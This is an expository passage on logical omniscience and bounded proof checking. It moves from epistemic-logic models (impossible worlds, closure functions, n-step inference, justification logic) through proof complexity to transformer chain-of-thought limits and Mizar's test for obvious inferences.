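If the easy steps come from a complete set of rules, an agent that believes whatever follows from its beliefs in one easy step must also believe everything that follows in a thousand.

Let R be a complete set of axioms and rules, so that whenever some premises entail a statement, a derivation using R leads from the premises to it. Let B be the set of everything an agent believes, and suppose that B is closed under single steps:

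- Every axiom of R is in B.
- If one application of a rule in R leads from statements in B to ψ, then ψ is in B.

Suppose the agent believes every statement in a set Γ, and Γ entails φ. Since R is complete, there is a derivation of φ from Γ. We can show by induction on m that B contains the last line of every m-line derivation from Γ.

1. If m = 1, the only line is a member of Γ or an axiom of R, and B contains both.
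2. Suppose the claim is true of all derivations with at most m lines, and consider one with m + 1 lines. If its last line is a member of Γ or an axiom, B contains it as before. Otherwise the last line follows by one application of a rule from some earlier lines. Each of these is the last line of a shorter derivation, consisting of the lines down to that point, so B contains it. One application of a rule therefore leads from statements in B to the last line, and since B is closed under single steps, it contains the last line too.

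So the agent believes φ. Because m has no limit, an agent of this sort who believes the axioms of set theory also believes Fermat's Last Theorem, if the axioms entail it.

Bjerring and Skipper call this a collapse, and they apply it to worlds as well as beliefs. If every trivial consequence of what is true at a world is also true there, then the world is closed under full logical consequence. So we can't repair the impossible-worlds model by admitting only worlds whose contradictions take many steps to find.

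The argument also works backwards. Suppose an agent believes the axioms but not some theorem. Any derivation of the theorem contains a line that is the first one the agent does not believe. That line is either an axiom of R or follows in a single step from lines the agent believes, so the agent has missed something trivial. Mark Jago calls such cases epistemic oversights. He finds them bizarre but accepts that they must exist.

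In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, part of his 2001 doctoral thesis, Duc describes a dilemma between omniscience and incompetence. Logicians had avoided omniscience by weakening the principles of epistemic logic, but many of the resulting models allow agents who cannot draw even the simplest inferences. He thinks this is why designers of artificial agents kept using omniscient models, which at least describe agents that can reason.

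Jago's own response is that oversights are always indeterminate. We know that a non-omniscient agent must miss some trivial consequence, but we can never rationally say which one, much as we cannot say which shade in a gradual series is the last red one. Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple artificial agent that believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so we can say exactly what it has missed. The agent is also a competent reasoner within its limits, because it could answer "yes" at once if asked about p₂. Jago's indeterminacy does not explain this ability.

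### Agents with incomplete rules

The collapse requires a complete set of rules, so one way to avoid it is to give the agent an incomplete set. Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a July 2026 workshop paper, develops this option. Each agent has a belief base, which contains its explicit beliefs, and a function Cn that returns everything the agent can infer from a given set of statements. The agent implicitly believes φ if and only if φ is in Cn(base). Unlike in Levesque's account, implicit belief here depends on what the agent itself can deduce. Gutsche proves that ordinary possible-worlds models correspond exactly to the special case in which every agent's deduction is complete.

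The aim is to model people who hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. In Gutsche's example, someone pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves the price of their purchases. They spend €100 a year at the reduced price and believe that the subscription saves them money. In fact they save €100 a year and pay €120 for the subscription. An omniscient believer with these beliefs would also believe that 0 = 1, but a real customer doesn't because they haven't done the sum.

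Gutsche also suggests organising an agent's reasoning around questions, so that it applies a rule only when the premises and the conclusion all bear on the same question. Suppose Alice finds a restaurant cheap. She believes that Bob calls a restaurant cheap whenever she finds it cheap, and that she finds a restaurant expensive whenever he calls it cheap. If she treats her opinion and Bob's as separate questions, she never combines these beliefs or notices the contradiction.

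The function Cn has to be idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time yields nothing new: Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X). This rules out an agent that can take only one step from any set of statements, because applying its function twice would yield what follows in two steps. Agents in this model can lack rules, but they can use the rules they have any number of times. If Alice's function includes case-splitting along with modus ponens, she passes variant A and can also bridge any other gap that those rules can bridge, whatever its length. Without case-splitting or something equivalent, she fails variant A. Gutsche mentions that one could replace closure functions with arbitrary functions, which would allow a limit on the number of steps.

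### Knowledge after some thought

Duc had proposed a different way out in 1997. Accepting modus ponens, he argued, does not mean already knowing everything that it yields. It means that if you know P and "if P then Q", and you carry out the inference, you will then know Q. He writes ⟨F⟩Kφ for "after some course of thought, the agent knows φ", and replaces the distribution axiom with this one:

KP ∧ K(P → Q) → ⟨F⟩KQ

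Another axiom guarantees that the agent does not forget what it knows while it is thinking. It applies only to statements that thinking cannot make false. This excludes "The agent does not know Q", for example, which could become false if the agent works out Q.

Duc shows that none of the usual forms of omniscience can be derived in his system. For example, an agent can know "P and Q" without knowing P at that moment. But if Q follows from P in propositional logic, and neither mentions knowledge, then an agent who knows P will know Q after some course of thought. Duc defines this notion of knowledge by its axioms and rules, and leaves open what an independent truth condition for it would be.

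By these rules, an agent who knows the premises of variant A will know D after some thought. But the thought can be of any length, so if we extended the system to set theory, the agent would also come to know Fermat's theorem after some thought. Duc's operator distinguishes what an agent knows now from what it could work out, but it does not distinguish variant A from variant B.

Duc addressed this in his thesis. In *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, he considers statements of the form "if asked about φ, the agent can reliably derive the answer within n units of time". "Reliably" excludes cases where the agent finishes quickly only because it happened to try the right method first, when another choice would have taken hours or never ended. As Klassen and colleagues note, however, the logic does little to determine how long a given statement takes to derive, so its users have to supply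 most of that information.

### Memory and nesting

Memory can run out as well as time. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), in *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, model agents that can hold only a fixed number of formulas. At each step an agent can read a premise into memory or infer a new formula from those already there, overwriting an old one if necessary. The agent believes φ at a given step if and only if φ is in its memory at that step.

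Their agents reason by resolution, a rule that takes "P or Q" and "not P or R" and yields "Q or R". Written in this form, the premises of variant A are "not E or F", "E or F" and "not F or D". An agent with room for two formulas can proceed as follows:

| Step | Operation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Empty |
| 2 | Read | not E or F |
| 3 | Read | not E or F; E or F |
| 4 | Infer | F; E or F |
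| 5 | Read | F; not F or D |
| 6 | Infer | F; D |

The agent first believes D at step 6. If its memory could hold only one formula, it would never believe D, because resolution needs two at once.

Memory and time can substitute for each other. Alechina and colleagues give an example with seven premises in which an agent with room for three formulas takes 17 steps, because it must derive one intermediate result twice. With room for four formulas, it takes 14. Communication can substitute for both memory and time. In another example, a single agent needs eight steps and room for three formulas, while two agents, each with room for two formulas, finish in six steps by passing one message. A gap can therefore be too wide for a checker with little memory, even if it has plenty of time.

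Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit the modal depth of the statements an agent can know. The modal depth of a statement is the number of "knows" operators nested inside one another. "8 divides n² − 1" has depth 0, "Ann knows that 8 divides n² − 1" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Ann knows it" has depth 2. Each agent also has a depth, and it knows φ if and only if its depth is at least that of φ and φ is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

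This is useful for puzzles about what people know about one another. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see their own. Someone tells the children that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, an agent can solve the puzzle only if its depth is at least k − 1 and it knows that its depth is at least k − 1.

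However, the limit does not help with ordinary proofs. The distribution axiom remains valid in this logic, and an agent of any depth knows every logical truth that contains no knowledge operator. Neither Fermat's theorem nor D contains one, so even an agent of depth 0 treats variants A and B alike.

### What an agent can infer in n steps

Bjerring and Skipper distinguish what an agent believes from what it can come to believe with little effort. They measure effort by counting applications of inference rules from a set R. A consequence is trivial for an agent if the agent can derive it in at most n applications.

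Their semantics keeps the impossible worlds of the American stance and adds a way of moving between them. Each impossible world amounts to a set of statements. An n-expansion of a world is another impossible world that contains all the same statements, and possibly others that follow from them within n steps. For example, suppose a world contains only "if P then Q" and "not Q". If R contains modus tollens, which derives "not P" from those two statements, then adding "not P" gives a 1-expansion of that world.

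The formula Bφ is true if φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible. The formula ⟨n⟩Bφ, which means "the agent believes φ after some n steps of reasoning", is true if we can choose an n-expansion of each of these worlds so that φ is true in all the chosen expansions. Possible worlds already contain all their consequences, so the only expansion of a possible world is itself.

Bjerring and Skipper replace the distribution axiom with a theorem that an agent who believes some premises can come to believe anything that follows from them within n steps, in at most n steps of reasoning. More generally, the steps add up. If an agent can reach P in one step and "if P then Q" in two, it can reach Q in four, because combining them takes one more step. This avoids the collapse, because the inductive proof relied on the agent being able to take one more step from anything it already believed.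 Here each further step increases the number in ⟨n⟩, and an agent limited to four steps cannot use Q as a new starting point until it has taken those four steps and come to believe Q.

The account suggests defining a bounded checker as one that accepts a line Lᵢ if and only if it can derive Lᵢ from Γ and the earlier lines L₁, …, Lᵢ₋₁ in at most n applications of the rules in R. In variant A, D is two resolution steps from the three premises, so the checker accepts D if n is at least 2. It rejects variant B unless n is enormous, and it always rejects variant C if its rules are sound. It can also accept two steps separately and reject the single step that combines them, which no omniscient checker does. Deleting lines from a proof that the checker accepts can therefore make the checker reject it.

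The bounded checker still has some of the omniscient checker's faults on a smaller scale. It passes the student who inferred that 8 divides n² − 1 from the fact that 4 does, because it can derive that conclusion from the premises in two steps anyway. And when it rejects a line, we can't tell whether the line follows by a longer derivation or has a counterexample. To distinguish these cases, we would need something like the three answers of algorithmic knowledge.

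### Is the number of steps arbitrary?

Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave n and R open, so the same model can describe an experienced logician or a very simple program. One could object that this lets us get any verdict we like by choosing n.

The step count fails as a definition of what is obvious to everyone. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, Duc rejects the idea that a logical truth is obvious if it has a proof of fewer than n steps, because the length of a proof depends on the system of rules. D takes two steps by resolution, but it would take only one if R contained a rule leading straight from the three premises to D. Variant B would also take one step if R contained Fermat's theorem as an axiom. Duc rejects modal depth as a test too, because many theorems of depth 1 are far from obvious. He concludes that we should let agents keep all their rules but limit how often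 they can apply them.

That proposal also involves counting steps, but the objection doesn't hold when we apply the proposal to a particular checker. A proof-checking program's code fixes its rules, R, and we can measure n by testing how many steps the program completes before its deadline. Language models don't come with a list of rules, so we would have to infer both R and n from the steps that a model accepts and rejects, and several combinations might fit equally well.

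If R is complete and n is at least 1, the choice of n does not affect which theorems an author can prove to the checker's satisfaction, because the author can always write out every line of a derivation and the checker will accept each one. A larger n only lets the author leave out more lines. People who disagree about n disagree about how much a proof should spell out, which might differ between a beginners' textbook and a research article.

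More seriously, a simple count treats all steps alike, although joining two statements with "and" is easier than most other inferences. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki, 2017) extends a step-by-step model with impossible worlds so that it tracks the resources an agent uses. In later work, Solaki assigns each rule of inference its own level of cognitive effort and each agent a limited capacity. This is more realistic than a single n, though someone still has to find out how much effort each rule takes. Artemov and Kuznets avoid fixed numbers by asking how fast the effort grows as statements get longer.

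The count also leaves out search. ⟨n⟩Bφ is true if some chain of n steps leads to φ, even if the agent doesn't know which one. If ten inferences are available at every point, there are a million chains of six steps. The author's next line helps by giving the checker a target, but it doesn't show which lines are missing. Duc's requirement of reliability applies here because a checker with a six-step limit may be unable to rely on finding a six-step derivation in time.

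### The models compared

The models differ most in how they treat a step that the earlier lines entail but the checker has not verified.

| Model | When the agent knows or believes φ | Omitted step in variant A | Entailed but unverified step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit belief | φ is true in every possible world left open | Believed | Believed all the same |
| Levesque's explicit belief | φ is true in every situation left open, including incomplete and contradictory ones | Need not be believed | Not believed, unless it follows in a weaker logic |
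| Levels of belief | φ is within reach of k nested case splits | Believed at level 1 | In a higher level |
| Awareness | φ is true in every world left open and is on the agent's list | Known if it is on the list | Not on the list |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in every world left open, possible or impossible | Depends on which worlds we admit | Not true in some world left open |
| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to φ | Depends on the algorithm | "?" |
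| Closure functions | φ is in Cn(base) | Believed if the agent's rules are strong enough | Outside Cn(base) |
| Duc's ⟨F⟩ operator | Axioms only, with no separate truth condition | Known after some thought | Known after some thought, however long |
| Bounded memory | φ is in memory at the current step | Believed at step 6, with room for two formulas | Not in memory |
| Bounded modal depth | φ is true in every state left open and no deeper than the agent | Known | Known, if it does not mention knowledge |
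| Inference in n steps | φ is true in every world left open, and the agent can add what follows in n steps | Within reach if n is at least 2 | More than n steps away |

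## The cost of checking a proof and of filling its gaps

Whether a bounded checker can finish a task depends on its budget and on how quickly the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. Computational complexity theory studies this growth. Theorists call a method efficient if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

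This division is crude. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But methods this odd rarely come up, and the division hardly depends on the type of computer or on how one encodes the input.

### Checking, deciding and searching

Checking a complete formal proof takes little computation. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, define a proof so that it must be checkable in polynomial time, and conventional systems meet this condition easily. Suppose a proof has m lines and its only rule is modus ponens. Each line that is not an axiom or a premise must follow from two earlier lines, so a checker has fewer than m² pairs to try for each line and fewer than m³ in all. If the proof's author cites the two lines each time, the checker needs only one comparison per line.

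Deciding whether a propositional formula is valid seems to be much harder without a proof to check. A formula with n basic statements has a truth table with 2ⁿ rows. If the formula is not valid, a single row is enough to show this, and checking that row is quick. If it is valid, nobody knows whether similarly short evidence always exists.

A yes-or-no problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. Propositional validity is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is in co-NP and every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it efficiently. Cook and Reckhow prove that some proof system has polynomially short proofs of all propositional tautologies if and only if NP = co-NP. They conjecture that no conventional proof system has such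 short proofs for all tautologies.

First-order validity is harder still, because no mechanical procedure can decide it, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s. A program that tries every possible proof in turn will eventually find one if the statement is valid, but may run forever if it is not. There is also no computable limit on the length of the shortest proof of a valid statement. If there were, a program could decide validity by searching up to that limit and answering "no" if it found no proof.

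A bounded checker can therefore check complete formal proofs without false acceptances or false rejections, as long as its budget is large enough to read them. It cannot do the same for gaps in general, because no budget is enough to decide every first-order gap, and a polynomial budget is enough to decide every propositional gap only if P = NP.

Whether a gap in a proof can be filled is decidable if the length of the missing part is limited. In 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can try all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, but Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000 the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before it finished. Gödel saw no obvious reason why a much faster method could not exist. He wrote that if a method took only about n or n² steps, machines could take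 over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

If P = NP, some such method runs in polynomial time. For variant B, a checker could then fill the gap in time polynomial in n, the length of a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it.

### Two tests of feasible knowledge

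Artemov and Kuznets use these ideas to treat omniscience as a question of how much work it takes to prove something. A theory makes its agents objectionably omniscient if it credits them with knowledge they cannot feasibly prove. Let A be a valid knowledge claim, meaning a theorem of the form "φ is known", and let |A| be its length.

- A theory passes the weak test if there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid knowledge claim A, the statement φ has a proof of length at most P(|A|).
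- It passes the strong test if a fixed procedure can construct a proof of φ from A in time polynomial in |A|.

The weak test guarantees that a short proof of φ exists, and the strong test guarantees that the agent can find it. Both set the budget by the length of the claim that the agent knows φ, rather than the length of φ itself, so the proof may be longer when the claim contains more information about how the agent knows φ.

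In Hintikka's logic, the claim is Kφ, which is only one symbol longer than φ. The logic fails the weak test unless NP = co-NP:

1. Suppose it passes. If φ is a theorem, so is Kφ, by necessitation. So φ has a proof of length at most P(|φ| + 1).
2. That proof is a short certificate that φ is a theorem. The problem of recognising theorems is therefore in NP.
3. The theorems include all propositional tautologies and no other propositional formulas. So recognising tautologies is in NP too.
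4. Recognising tautologies is co-NP-complete, and if any co-NP-complete problem is in NP, then NP = co-NP.

The argument for the strong test is similar. Suppose a procedure can construct a proof of φ from any valid Kφ in polynomial time. We can run it on Kφ for any formula φ, valid or not, and check the output. If the output is a proof of φ, φ is a theorem; otherwise it is not. This would decide in polynomial time which formulas are tautologies, so P would equal NP.

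Duc's claim ⟨F⟩Kφ, which means "after some course of thought, the agent knows φ", also fails unless NP = co-NP, because the formula is only a few symbols longer than φ however much thought the agent needs. Restricting necessitation to axioms doesn't help either, because the logic still has the same theorems, only with longer proofs.

Artemov and Kuznets then add information to the claim in stages. They start with the claim that the agent can learn φ in n steps, and count n towards the claim's length. This claim passes the weak test if we measure proofs by their number of lines. The number n must count as n strokes, since otherwise a seven-digit number could stand for a proof a million lines long. If the claim also describes how the steps fit together, it passes the weak test even when we measure proofs by their number of symbols. If it also names the axioms, it passes the strong test, and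 the result is a form of justification logic.

### Claims that carry their proofs

Justification logic, which Artemov introduced in 1995, replaces Kφ with t:φ, which means "t is a justification for φ". The term t records how the agent got to φ. Variables stand for the justifications of assumptions, and constants for those of axioms. The distribution axiom becomes

s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ)

The agent can still perform modus ponens, but each use makes the term longer.

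Variant A shows what such a term contains. As before, E is "k is even", F is "k(k + 1) is even" and D is "8 divides n² − 1". Let x, y and z be justifications for the premises E → F, ¬E → F and F → D, and let c be the constant for the logical axiom (E → F) → ((¬E → F) → F). Then:

1. c·x is a justification for (¬E → F) → F.
2. (c·x)·y is a justification for F.
3. z·((c·x)·y) is a justification for D.

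The term for D contains the term for F, the remark that variant A leaves out. A checker that receives the whole term can recover the remark without searching for it.

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets show that a computer can check these claims in polynomial time by working out what each part of the term justifies, starting from the innermost parts. The computer must know what the constants mean, for example from a finite list of axioms included in the claim. If one constant can stand for several axiom schemes (patterns with infinitely many instances), the computer may have to guess which one the author used, and in that case Artemov and Kuznets prove only that the logic passes the weak test. The phrase "by a standard result" in an informal proof creates a similar difficulty, because the reader has to work out which result the author meant.

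An agent described in this way loses no reasoning ability. Artemov proved that every theorem of S4, a standard logic of knowledge, becomes a theorem of his justification logic if we replace each K with a suitable term. Conversely, replacing the terms in any theorem of his logic with K gives a theorem of S4.

Even in justification logic, if NP and co-NP are different, some tautologies have no justification of polynomial length, so the claim to know them must itself be very long. The tests also depend on how one measures proof length, and any theory would pass the weak test if every proof counted as having length 1. The tests cover only knowledge of theorems, and Artemov and Kuznets leave knowledge from assumptions, as in the example of variant A, to future work.

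For a checker, Kφ differs from t:φ as variant B differs from a complete proof. Variant B's single line states the theorem without any of the proof, and a checker with polynomial resources has no general way to supply the missing steps. If an author provides t, the same checker can come to know φ within those limits. A proof can therefore give a bounded agent knowledge it lacked, while an omniscient agent would have no use for one.

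Aaronson takes a related view, treating much of our knowledge as knowing how to answer an infinite family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone can know how to multiply quickly without knowing how to factor quickly, even though 43 × 37 = 1591 answers one question from each family. Similarly, a checker can know how to check any formal proof without knowing how to find one. Such abilities can build on one another without leading to omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave axioms for the efficiently computable functions, one of which is that composing two such functions gives a third. The axioms yield exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, whereas closing beliefs under single steps of inference leads to omniscience. Aaronson admits that this shifts part of the problem to explaining how an agent learns a new method.

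### The price of a missing line

Suppose ten inferences are possible at every point in a proof and k lines are missing between two written ones. A blind search tries all ten possible first lines, then all ten continuations of each, and so on, for about 10ᵏ candidates. The checker tests whether the next written line follows from each candidate.

| Missing lines | Candidates | Time at a million candidates per second |
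|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | A thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| 9 | 10⁹ | About 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10¹² | About 12 days |
| 18 | 10¹⁸ | About 32,000 years |

A checker that can try a million candidates can therefore fill a gap of k = 6 lines, and one that can try a thousand times as many can fill only three more. The proof's author can reduce the number of candidates much more easily. If six lines are missing and the author supplies the fourth, gaps of three and two lines remain, and the checker needs to try only 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 candidates.

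The number of missing lines depends on the rules, but Cook and Reckhow show that the choice of rules makes only a limited difference within a large family of proof systems called Frege systems. A Frege system has a finite set of rule patterns, such as modus ponens and some axiom schemes, that together can derive every propositional consequence. If two Frege systems have the same connectives, one can translate a proof from the first into the second by replacing each use of a rule with a fixed derivation, which increases the number of lines by at most a constant factor.

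A constant factor in proof length matters little for checking but a great deal for search. If a change of rules doubles the number of missing lines from six to twelve, the checker has twice as many lines to check once they are filled in, but a blind search with ten choices per line has a million times as many candidates.

### What better search changes

Most programs use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to choose which inferences to try first, rather than searching blindly. If a good heuristic leaves only two plausible inferences at each point, a program with a limit of a million candidates can fill a gap of 19 missing lines, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288. The heuristic may discard an inference that was needed and so leave a valid step unverified. But it need not cause the checker to accept an invalid step, because the checker can test the missing lines against the rules before accepting the step, however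 the program found them.

A program can fill gaps in a proof without guessing when every premise is either a plain fact or a rule of the form "if P and Q, then R", with any number of conditions. Logicians call these Horn clauses. The program applies every rule whose conditions it has established, adds the conclusions to the established facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the premises mention N basic statements, this takes at most about N rounds, even for a derivation with thousands of missing lines. The number of candidates does not multiply, because drawing one conclusion never prevents the program from drawing another.

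Other gaps depend on noticing the right pattern. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. For any particular n, one can write it as a propositional formula. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, calls these formulas the prime example of tautologies that are hard to prove in weaker systems. Aaronson gives the example of n = 1,000, for which the standard solvers of the time would keep trying arrangements of pigeons for an exponential number of steps, while a person who counts the pigeons and holes sees at once that no arrangement will work.

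Stronger proof systems can do something similar. Cook and Reckhow's extended Frege systems allow a proof to introduce abbreviations for formulas, and the pigeonhole principle has short proofs in these systems. A well-chosen definition can therefore make a gap much smaller, and may be the most useful thing for an author to write down.

If P and NP are different, no heuristic can quickly fill every gap that has a short proof. According to the encyclopedia article *Proof complexity*, Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. Resolution would be automatable if some procedure could always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest resolution proof. Even when an author truthfully says that a step has a short justification, finding it may take the checker too long.

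### Verdicts given in a single pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, and a full pass through the layers produces one new token. A longer proof adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the model gets no more steps that can build on one another in each pass.

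*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier theorems showing that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it answers as soon as it has read its input. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve it using gates for "and", "or", "not" and "most of the inputs are true". The proof replaces each layer of the transformer with a small circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. The proof assumes that the model's internal numbers have about log n digits, where n is the length of the input.

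A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much this adds to what a model can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results and later ones.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
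|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine, but solve nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| About n² | Decide whether a path of one-way links joins two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Whatever any computer program can do |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and some also need a small change to the usual design. The main construction uses one written token for each step of the computation it simulates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can.

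A single pass may be enough for a completely explicit proof. If every line cites its rule and the earlier lines it uses, a checker needs very little depth to test all the lines at once and confirm that none failed. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013), in *Small Depth Proof Systems*, note that every problem in NP has short proofs that circuits in AC⁰ can check. AC⁰ is TC⁰ without the majority gates, and its circuits cannot even compute whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

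*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ in one pass if they have enough blank tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold across several design variations. These theorems suggest that some transformer could check fully explicit formal proofs without writing out intermediate steps.

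If the author leaves out a long chain of simple inferences, a transformer that gives a verdict without working can fail on the gap, even though filling it takes only many steps in the right order and no insight or guessing. Merrill and Sabharwal list the satisfiability of Horn clauses among the P-complete problems, which are roughly as hard as any problem in P. Deciding whether a statement follows from Horn clauses is essentially the same problem. Unless TC⁰ = P, no transformer can solve it correctly for inputs of every length in a single pass. An ordinary program can solve it quickly, and so can a transformer that writes out enough intermediate conclusions.

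If a model writes "correct" and then explains why, the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict, because only tokens written before the verdict add steps to the computation behind it. The proof's author can also supply such steps. If the author writes out the whole chain, the checker can test all the conclusions in parallel instead of deriving each in turn.

A model can also do more computation without writing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to earlier work it cites, these can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. A long chain of inferences requires sequential steps, which can come from written tokens or from these repeated passes. Blank tokens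 don't provide such steps, since a model with padding alone stays within TC⁰.

All these limits assume that TC⁰ and P are different, which Kolaitis and Sengupta confirm is still unproved. They also concern the worst case as inputs grow without bound. Real models read a limited number of tokens, and a model with many layers may handle every chain of inferences that people usually leave out. It may also give the right verdict because it recognises the theorem, without following the argument. Conversely, a proof that some transformer can do a task does not show that training will produce one that does. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field. For now, the theorems give a reason to distrust single-pass verdicts on proofs with long omitted chains of inferences, but they don't predict how often such verdicts will be wrong.

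Writing out intermediate steps also does not reduce the computation that search requires. With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which is not enough to fill every propositional gap unless P = NP. A checker that can question two provers may still be able to judge claims that it could not settle alone. Even with unlimited steps, a transformer cannot decide first-order validity, because no computer program can.

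## Which steps count as obvious

Logicians have traditionally wanted each step of a deduction to be so simple that a person can see at once that it is correct. A proof-checking program needs a more exact test that it can apply. "Obvious Logical Inferences", a 1981 paper by the logician Martin Davis, proposed counting how often a step uses each of its premises, instead of counting the lines the step leaves out. The number of omitted lines is not enough, because it depends on the rules of inference.

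### One use of each premise

The test relies on a theorem that Jacques Herbrand proved around 1930. Many premises are general, such as the transitivity of divisibility: for all x, y and z, if x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z. A substitution instance of this premise replaces the variables with particular terms, as in "if 2 divides a and a divides b, then 2 divides b". Herbrand showed that whenever general premises entail a conclusion, a finite number of their instances is enough to prove it. A Herbrand proof has three parts:

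1. Assume that the conclusion is false, and name any objects that this assumption or the premises say exist.
2. Choose substitution instances of the general statements.
3. Show by propositional logic that the chosen instances contradict the assumption. Simple statements such as "2 divides a" count as units here.

The second part is the hard one, since in general nothing limits how many instances a proof may need, so the test sets a limit. Alama (2012) says in *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, roughly, that a conclusion is an obvious inference from some premises if it has a Herbrand proof that uses at most one substitution instance of each premise. Alama traces this tradition to Davis and Piotr Rudnicki. In 1987, Rudnicki defined a class of obvious inferences that a program can recognise, with proof checkers and the teaching of logic in mind.

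Suppose we know that 2 divides a and that a divides b, and we conclude that 2 divides b. The inference is obvious because we need only one instance of transitivity, the one quoted above, to contradict the assumption that 2 does not divide b.

If we add the premise that b divides c and conclude that 2 divides c, the inference is also valid, but it fails the test. Only an instance of transitivity ending in "2 divides c" could contradict the assumption that 2 does not divide c, and such an instance has the form "if 2 divides y and y divides c, then 2 divides c". If y is a, we need to know that a divides c. If y is b, we need to know that 2 divides b. Neither is a premise, and no other choice of y works. A Herbrand proof has to use transitivity twice, once to show that 2 divides b and once to conclude that 2 divides c.

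Few readers would notice any difference in difficulty between these inferences, so the test is stricter than people are. It is also more lenient in one way, because it places no limit on the propositional part of the proof. A premise without variables has only one instance, itself, so every entailment between such premises counts as obvious, including the pigeonhole formulas that ordinary solvers cannot handle.

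The result can also depend on how someone has worded a premise. Variant A goes from n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) to the conclusion that 8 divides n² − 1. Suppose that the premises include "k is even or k + 1 is even" and "for all m, if m is even, then 8 divides 4m", along with this rule:

- For all x and y, if x is even or y is even, then xy is even.

The step passes, with k for x, k + 1 for y, and k(k + 1) for m. But suppose the textbook gives the rule in another form:

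- For all x and y, if x is even, then xy and yx are both even.

The two forms are logically equivalent, but with the new wording, substituting k for x covers only the case where k is even. The case where k + 1 is even needs another instance of the same rule, so the step fails.

### How the Mizar checker works

Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec designed in 1973, is a language for writing formal proofs and a program that checks them. Its developers have tried for decades to build a notion of obviousness into a working system. Carneiro (2023) reports in *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* that Mizar's library contains more than 65,000 theorems.

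A Mizar author writes a statement, then the word "by", then the labels of the earlier lines and theorems that support it. If the checker can't confirm the step, it prints "This inference is not accepted", and the author has to cite something else or prove the step. *Mizar Proof Structure*, from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for theorem provers, explains that accepted steps are meant to be neither too strong nor too simple for people to understand.

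Carneiro, who rewrote the program from its source code, describes what happens to each step:

1. The checker collects the adjectives that apply to each object, such as "finite" or "positive", and adds others that follow from rules registered in the library.
2. It assumes that the conclusion is false, combines this assumption with the premises, expands some definitions and splits the result into cases. It has to refute every case.
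3. Within each case it groups together terms that it knows to be equal. It also does arithmetic and simple algebra here, so 2 + 2 = 4 and (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 need no justification. If one group turns out to be both positive and negative, the case is refuted.
4. If the case survives, the checker takes each general premise in turn and looks for an instance that contradicts something else in the case. If no single premise works, it tries them in pairs. Then it stops.

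The last stage makes the checker incomplete by design. A step that needs three general premises at once fails unless an earlier stage has dealt with one of them, even if the step uses each premise only once. A rejection is therefore no reason to think the step is false.

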